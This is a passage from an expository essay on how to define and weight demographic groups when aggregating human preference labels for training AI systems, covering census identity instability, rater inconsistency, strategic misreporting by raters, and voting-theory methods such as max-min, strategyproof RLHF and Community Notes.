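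**Legal categories.** Anti-discrimination laws list attributes such as race, sex, religion and disability. Legislatures that answer to voters chose these attributes, often after long experience of mistreatment, and a developer cannot alter them to suit a result. These are strong reasons to use legal categories when the aim is to prevent discrimination. But the laws differ between countries, and they usually list attributes without specifying how to divide them. For example, a law may protect religion without specifying whether Christians are one group or three, which affects the result of equal weighting.

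**Self-organised communities.** People can be grouped by the organisations they belong to, such as churches, trade unions and disability associations. Members chose to join, and many of these organisations have ways of deciding who speaks for them. They can also object when a developer misdescribes them. If groups have claims of their own, these are the groups most likely to have them, unlike people aged 35 to 44, who have made no collective claims. However, people who belong to no organisation would not be represented, and under equal weights an organisation could gain influence by splitting in two.

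**Measured disagreement.** Group weights matter only where groups disagree, so it makes sense to choose groups by looking for disagreement in the labels. This can reveal divisions that no law mentions and leave out attributes that are irrelevant to a topic. Wu and colleagues select demographic attributes separately for each survey question instead of using a fixed list. However, a search through enough possible groups will always find one that, by chance, looks badly served. Brodkey and colleagues reduced this risk by setting aside about 10% of their data for choosing groups and testing the method on the rest. Wu and Bodhwani add that a cluster that predicts labels well may not correspond to any real community. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a group deserves extra weight, since people who share a prejudice may agree strongly with one another.

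Choosing which groups count is partly a value judgement, so the people affected have a good claim to make it through a public process. Unlike a statute or a clustering algorithm, a citizens' assembly could hear from people who think the list of groups leaves them out, and publish its reasons. But the organisers first have to choose the participants and a voting rule, which raises the same question of who counts, and a majority could still leave an unpopular minority off the list.

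Aggregation may be possible without naming groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, that votes on candidate responses. It suggests choosing jurors by justified representation, the constraint described earlier for lists of comments, so that any sufficiently large group is represented. Being represented on the jury doesn't guarantee a group influence over the result, because the jurors still have to choose one response.

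No source seems adequate alone. As a reasonable compromise, developers could take attributes from law, let the communities concerned help define the categories, and use measured disagreement to find combinations the list has missed. Whatever the source, they should fix and publish the list before they see which response each version selects. They should then repeat the calculation with other plausible lists, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend for comparisons between groups. If the selected response changes as easily as in the three-group example, the result depends on the list, and developers need to defend the list they used.

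## Why group membership has to be stable

A developer that publishes its list of groups in advance can't later pick whichever list suits it. But people can still move between the groups on the list, and the groups themselves can change. Group weights depend on four kinds of stability:

- **Answers.** Someone who answers the same questions twice should name the same group and mostly prefer the same responses.
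- **Categories.** A category should cover the same kind of people in every country and survey. "Asian" usually suggests Indian or Pakistani heritage in Britain, but Chinese or Filipino heritage in the United States.
- **Raters and users.** A group's raters should still resemble its users when people use the assistant. If raters aged 18 to 34 supplied labels five years ago, nearly three in ten of them are now too old for that age band.
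- **Incentives.** People should not change group because the rule rewards them for it.

How much stable membership matters depends on why groups deserve weights at all. One of the best reasons is the argument about permanent minorities, discussed earlier in connection with equal weights.

### Losing again and again

Suppose 100 people face 100 decisions, each of which pleases 80 of them and disappoints 20. If the same 20 people always disagree with the rest, they are disappointed all 100 times and nobody else ever is. If the 20 are chosen at random each time, everyone is disappointed about 20 times, give or take 4. Average satisfaction is 80% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

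If the smaller side wins half of the 100 decisions, the average decision disappoints 50 people instead of 20. When the same 20 people are always in the minority, everyone loses 50 times, which helps those 20 at the expense of the other 80. When the minority keeps changing, everyone also loses about 50 times, but they would have lost only 20 times if the larger side had always won, so the change makes everyone worse off.

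Real disagreements fall somewhere in between. Suppose someone who lost the last decision has a 92% chance of losing the next, and someone who won has a 2% chance. Each decision still disappoints 20 people on average, but after 100 decisions about one person in nine has never lost, and the standard deviation of losses per person is 17 instead of 4. After 10,000 decisions, people have typically lost 2,000 times, give or take 170. Whether a minority counts as permanent therefore depends partly on how long people use the assistant.

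The legal scholar Lani Guinier wrote *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) about this problem. She argued that majority rule is fair only when majorities shift, because a fixed majority never needs anyone else's votes. In one of her examples, students at a Chicago high school voted on the music for their prom. Black students lost the vote on song after song and organised their own prom.

Guinier favoured cumulative voting, in which voters have as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate. With 100 voters and five seats, a minority of 20 can put 100 votes behind one candidate. The other 80 voters have 400 votes, or 80 for each of five candidates, so they cannot win every seat. Nobody has to record who belongs to the minority, because voters form groups by how they vote. But the method needs several seats and a prompt has only one response, so an assistant could apply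 the idea only across many prompts.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic decisions have less authority over a persistent minority, a group that nearly always loses. He distinguishes this from oppression by the majority, because the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well even though the two sides never agree on what good treatment is. His argument concerns governments, which people cannot easily leave, so it applies better to an assistant that a state adopts for all its citizens than to one of several competing products.

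The argument that repeated loss is unfair applies to matters of taste and value, which evidence can't settle. People who consistently prefer false medical claims should keep losing, because evidence can show whether a medical claim is true.

A more serious objection is that temporary groups can need protection too. People in a mental-health crisis are a small share of users at any time, and many recover. If an assistant serves them badly, good answers later may not undo the harm. So stable membership isn't necessary for every kind of protection. But these users need protection because the harm is severe, and a minimum standard for all such conversations would protect them better than giving their group extra weight.

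Repeated losses also fall on people rather than categories. Someone who stops describing herself as Irish but keeps the same preferences will keep losing the same disputes. Stable membership therefore matters mainly as a sign of stable disagreement, so it helps to know how often people change their recorded group and how often they change their preference labels.

### Changes in recorded identity

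*The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* (Simpson, Jivraj and Warren, 2016) compared the answers that the same people gave in two censuses, using a 1% sample of the population. The table shows some of the groups.

| Group in 2001 | People in the linked sample | In the same group in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| White British | 370,669 | 99% |
| Bangladeshi | 2,629 | 97% |
| Pakistani | 6,538 | 92% |
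| Indian | 10,243 | 88% |
| White and Black Caribbean | 1,767 | 78% |
| White Irish | 4,069 | 74% |
| Other White | 8,100 | 59% |
| Other Asian | 2,016 | 50% |
| Other Mixed | 1,093 | 30% |

The rate of change had doubled since the previous decade. Simpson and colleagues think that much more of the change came from a poor fit between people's sense of identity and the categories on the form than from lasting changes of identity. Changes in the wording, errors, and answers given by other household members also contributed. Categories that start with "Other" are among the least stable, and developers tend to create such categories when they merge small groups.

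If a small share of a large group moves to a small group, the small group's makeup can change substantially. In the sample, 689 people moved from White British to White Irish. They were 0.2% of the White British but about 18% of the people recorded as Irish in 2011. The same could happen with preference data. If 2% of group A's raters in the three-group example ticked C by mistake, those 16 people would be nearly a quarter of C's raters, and C's measured support for R1 would rise from 0.20 to 0.35.

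A group can also stay about the same size while its members change. Simpson and colleagues cite an Australian study in which about 10% of the Indigenous population of 2006 had left the category or not answered the question by 2011, while people entering it added about 13%. Population weights based on the 2006 and 2011 totals would hardly differ.

Some of these differences occur even between records from the same year. When statisticians matched England's 2011 census to that year's school records, 13% of 6.7 million children had different ethnic categories in the two sources. For children with one White parent and one African, Caribbean or Asian parent, the records agreed in only 54% to 62% of cases. A developer who takes group sizes from a census and membership from a recruitment website could face the same mismatch.

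American figures show a similar pattern. *America's Churning Races* (2014), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 9.8 million people, about 6% of those in its linked records, had a different recorded race or Hispanic origin in 2010 than in 2000. The linked records don't represent the whole population. According to N-IUSSP, an online magazine about population research, only 53% of non-Hispanic American Indians kept the same classification, and fewer than half of people in the other small groups did. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that only 40% of people who gave more than one race in the 2000 census did so again in a follow-up survey.

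A category's meaning can change even if people's answers don't. The number of Americans classified as multiracial rose 276% between 2010 and 2020. Newsday reported that two Princeton sociologists argued the increase was largely due to a change in how officials classified answers. The Census Bureau defended its method and said millions more people had given multiple answers.

Religious affiliation can also be unstable. Lim, MacGregor and Putnam (2010), in *Secular and Liminal*, found that about 30% of Americans who said they had no religion named one when asked again a year later. A similar number moved the other way, and the beliefs and practices of those who switched changed little on average. The repeated-loss argument may still apply to these people, since their preferences may well be stable, but a developer who relied on their latest answer would keep moving them between groups.

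### Changes in preference labels

Researchers seldom check whether raters repeat their own choices. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, report this kind of check.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Answers were less stable for comparisons with more conflicting considerations. Some people came to rely on fewer considerations over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should probably follow a considered change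 of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and that choices alone don't show which has occurred.

The evidence for assistants is more limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If all the other answers were reversals, people who depart from their usual choice a fifth of the time would be expected to agree with themselves 68% of the time. A fifth is also the top of the range in the kidney study.

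Random changes of this size narrow the gaps between groups, as in the earlier example of careless labels, but they keep the groups in the same order if all groups are equally inconsistent. But if one group's raters departed from their usual choice 40% of the time, its true support of 0.20 would appear as 0.44, and a max-min rule could overlook a group that clearly objects.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that demographics and ideology explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

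When the same person in PRISM rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

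A developer who discarded inconsistent raters to clean the data would also change which opinions it contained. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently. If the two readings are more common in different groups, the groups will seem to want different responses, but part of that difference will come from how they read the question. Clearer instructions would then work better than group weights.

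In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between two responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of 200 trials. This shows that raters pay limited attention to which response they picked, but not that they would choose differently a second time. Seeing the two responses side by side might have revealed the swap, but the page did not show them that way.

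### Claiming another group

Deliberately false answers about group membership are worse than careless ones because they are connected to the rule in use. Suppose 150 of group A's raters say they belong to C. Their opinions match those of the rest of A, and nobody's opinion changes.

| Response | A (650) | B (150) | C (200) | Equal-weight | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.617** | 0.40 |
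| R2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.608 | **0.525** |
| R3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The equal-weight rule now selects R1 instead of R2, and the max-min rule selects R2 instead of R3. Pooling still selects R1. C's original 50 members now make up a quarter of their group, so their share of the total weight under the equal-weight rule falls from 33% to 8%.

Far fewer raters would be enough to do this if they held certain opinions. Twelve raters from A who support R1, reject R2 and split evenly on R3 could make R1 the equal-weight choice by moving to C. Eleven who support R2 and reject R3 could make R2 the max-min choice.

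People can also stay in their own group and misreport their labels. Suppose 31 of B's raters prefer both R2 and R3 to the baseline, but like R2 more. If they say they prefer the baseline to R3, B's support for R3 falls from 0.50 to 0.29. That is just below R2's lowest support in any group, 0.30, so max-min selects R2.

Each rule can be gamed in a different way. Equal weights reward people for joining a small group, while population weights based on reported numbers reward a group for exaggerating its size. Max-min rewards people for rejecting compromises they find acceptable. Pooling rewards people for supplying more labels, and An and Du note that it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences because it resembles a Borda count. A rater can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

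Paid raters are more likely to misstate their group for money than to influence the result, which most of them probably don't care much about. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) showed in *Lie for a Dime* that some online workers misstate their characteristics to qualify for paid studies. When a study seeks a rare group, the liars can outnumber the group's real members even if they are a small proportion of the general pool. Recruiting more raters from small groups, the best remedy for noise, therefore makes false claims of membership more likely if the recruitment notice says who is eligible.

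### Training methods that discourage misreporting

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. They also show that, for a method that maximises average reward, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this rater claims to care enormously about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody, which pulls the policy away from what everyone else wants.

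With $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method may get only $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always choose one particular rater's favourite or always choose between the same two options. The other raters may hate that favourite, and both of the fixed options may be bad for everyone.

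Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for each feature. If five raters' values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the last rater claims 100. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more labels. The guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail.

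A median over raters also ignores a permanent minority of 20%, because the other 80% determine the middle value. Taking the median over groups would give small groups more influence and still limit exaggeration by any one group, but it would not address people claiming the wrong group. Max-min, by contrast, protects the group at the extreme, so it also responds to anyone who pretends to be at that extreme.

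Payments are another way to encourage honest reporting. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several hospitals or company departments that share the cost of training one assistant. Each reports its preferences and its size. Without payments, a group can usually gain by claiming to like its least favourite response even less than it does. Sun and colleagues adapt a standard scheme from auction theory in which each group pays for the loss its report causes the others, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. This could suit paying customers, but charging a religious minority for disagreeing makes little sense.

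In pooled training, how much people can exaggerate depends partly on how firm their preferences are. Someone who honestly chooses $y_1$ 60% of the time can raise that to 100% by always choosing it, while someone who already chooses it 99% of the time can add almost nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a related result for ordinary RLHF, where the extra room for manipulation from inconsistent choices becomes small when raters are decisive. The unstable labels described above therefore leave more room for strategic labeling.

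Developers can take simpler precautions against false claims of membership. They can record raters' groups before the raters know how the groups will count, or use records collected for another purpose. They can also check whether a group grows suddenly after they announce the rule. Asking a church or tribal authority to confirm membership would be more reliable, but many people would reasonably refuse to let an AI company check their religion or ancestry.

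### Clustering raters by their labels

Several methods avoid the problem of false declarations by not asking for membership at all. MaxMin-RLHF includes one for data without recorded groups. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's labels together.
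2. Refit each reward model to the labels of the raters assigned to it.

When Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on their 60 simulated raters, the algorithm put every rater in the right group by the fourth round. But simulated raters follow fixed instructions, and the researchers had set the number of groups to two in advance.

Real raters are harder to sort. Suppose one type of person chooses the more detailed response 60% of the time and another type chooses it 40% of the time. We would identify someone's type correctly from five labels 68% of the time. With 41 labels, the average in PRISM, this rises to about 90%. Estimating probabilities of membership, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, is more sensible when the labels leave a rater's type uncertain.

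Clustering people by their labels suits the repeated-loss argument because it groups those who repeatedly disagree in the same way. People cannot join a group just by declaring membership. But the groups are stable only if the same people keep disagreeing on new prompts, and groups found in answers to political questions may not predict disagreements about recipes. A few people could also coordinate unusual labels to try to form their own cluster, and under max-min a tiny cluster counts as much as a huge one.

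### The Community Notes model

Community Notes gives each person a position on a scale instead of a group. Its model, as Konya and colleagues describe it, predicts person $p$'s vote on statement $s$ as

$$\hat v(s,p) \approx \mu + i_p + i_s + f_p \cdot f_s ,$$

where agreement is 1 and disagreement is −1. The term $\mu$ is a general tendency to agree, and $i_p$ is person $p$'s own tendency to agree with everything. The product $f_p \cdot f_s$ captures the main division between voters. It is positive when the person and the statement lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. What remains is $i_s$, the statement's appeal after allowing for its slant, and the method favours statements for which $i_s$ is high.

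Suppose 90% of voters have $f_p = 1$ and 10% have $f_p = -1$, and set $\mu$ and $i_p$ to zero.

| Statement | $i_s$ | $f_s$ | Larger side's predicted vote | Smaller side's predicted vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| Bridging | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The average vote favours the partisan statement, while $i_s$ favours the one that both sides like.

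Konya and colleagues describe $i_s$ as independent of the sides, but this depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the larger side's position is 0.2 and the smaller side's is −1.8, raising the partisan statement's $i_s$ to 0.58 gives exactly the same predictions but ranks that statement first. Both versions fit the votes equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalties that the fitting procedure places on large parameters. A penalty on voters' positions favours the second version, in which $i_s$ equals the average vote and the larger side wins, while a penalty on $i_s$ favours the first. The sizes of the sides can therefore still affect the result, although Konya and colleagues reduced this risk by also penalising slanted statements.

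This model needs the main division to be stable, but individual people can move gradually along the scale as they cast new votes. If the main dispute shifts from party politics to religion, the same statement can have a different slant and a different $i_s$. Because there is only one scale, a small group whose disagreements don't follow the main division hardly affects the model. The group could lose constantly, and the model still wouldn't represent it as a side.

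### Giving each favourite its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines new groups for every prompt. Everyone with the same favourite response forms a group, and the assistant should give each response about as often as people rank it first.

Those shares can't be read directly from pairwise labels, but the labels do give an upper limit on each one. People whose favourite is $y$ prefer it to every alternative, so their share cannot exceed the lowest share that $y$ wins in any comparison. The method calculates this limit for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to it.

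For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, another 25% rank them Y, X, Z, and the remaining 15% rank them Z, Y, X.

| Response | Ranked first by | Lowest share in any comparison | Probability of being given |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Y | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Z | 15% | 15% | 13% |

The probabilities are close to the true shares, but no method can always recover those shares from pairwise totals. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly in a second population, where half rank them Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y. Y is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two populations by collecting several labels from each rater and recording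 who gave them.

A group can still gain by misreporting its preferences, but the gain is limited. If X's supporters falsely rank Y last, Y's limit falls from 40% to 25%, and the probability of X rises from 52% to 60%, the most they can achieve. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share $w$ can never push its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, and the maximum is usually lower. When they simulated choosing a film using 1,297 people's rankings, misreporting gained a group an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary RLHF and less than 0.1 under one version of their method. The fully proportional version chose less popular films, however, which beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

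This method does not need stable group membership. People can belong to a different group on every prompt, and nobody has to keep a record. It still needs meaningful labels and raters whose preferences match those of the users. It may also give a permanent minority less than equal weights would. With two responses to each prompt, a fixed minority of 20% would get its preferred response about 20% of the time, in proportion to its size, instead of never. Like other policies that take turns, it may also answer a single medical question with the response that only 15% of people wanted.
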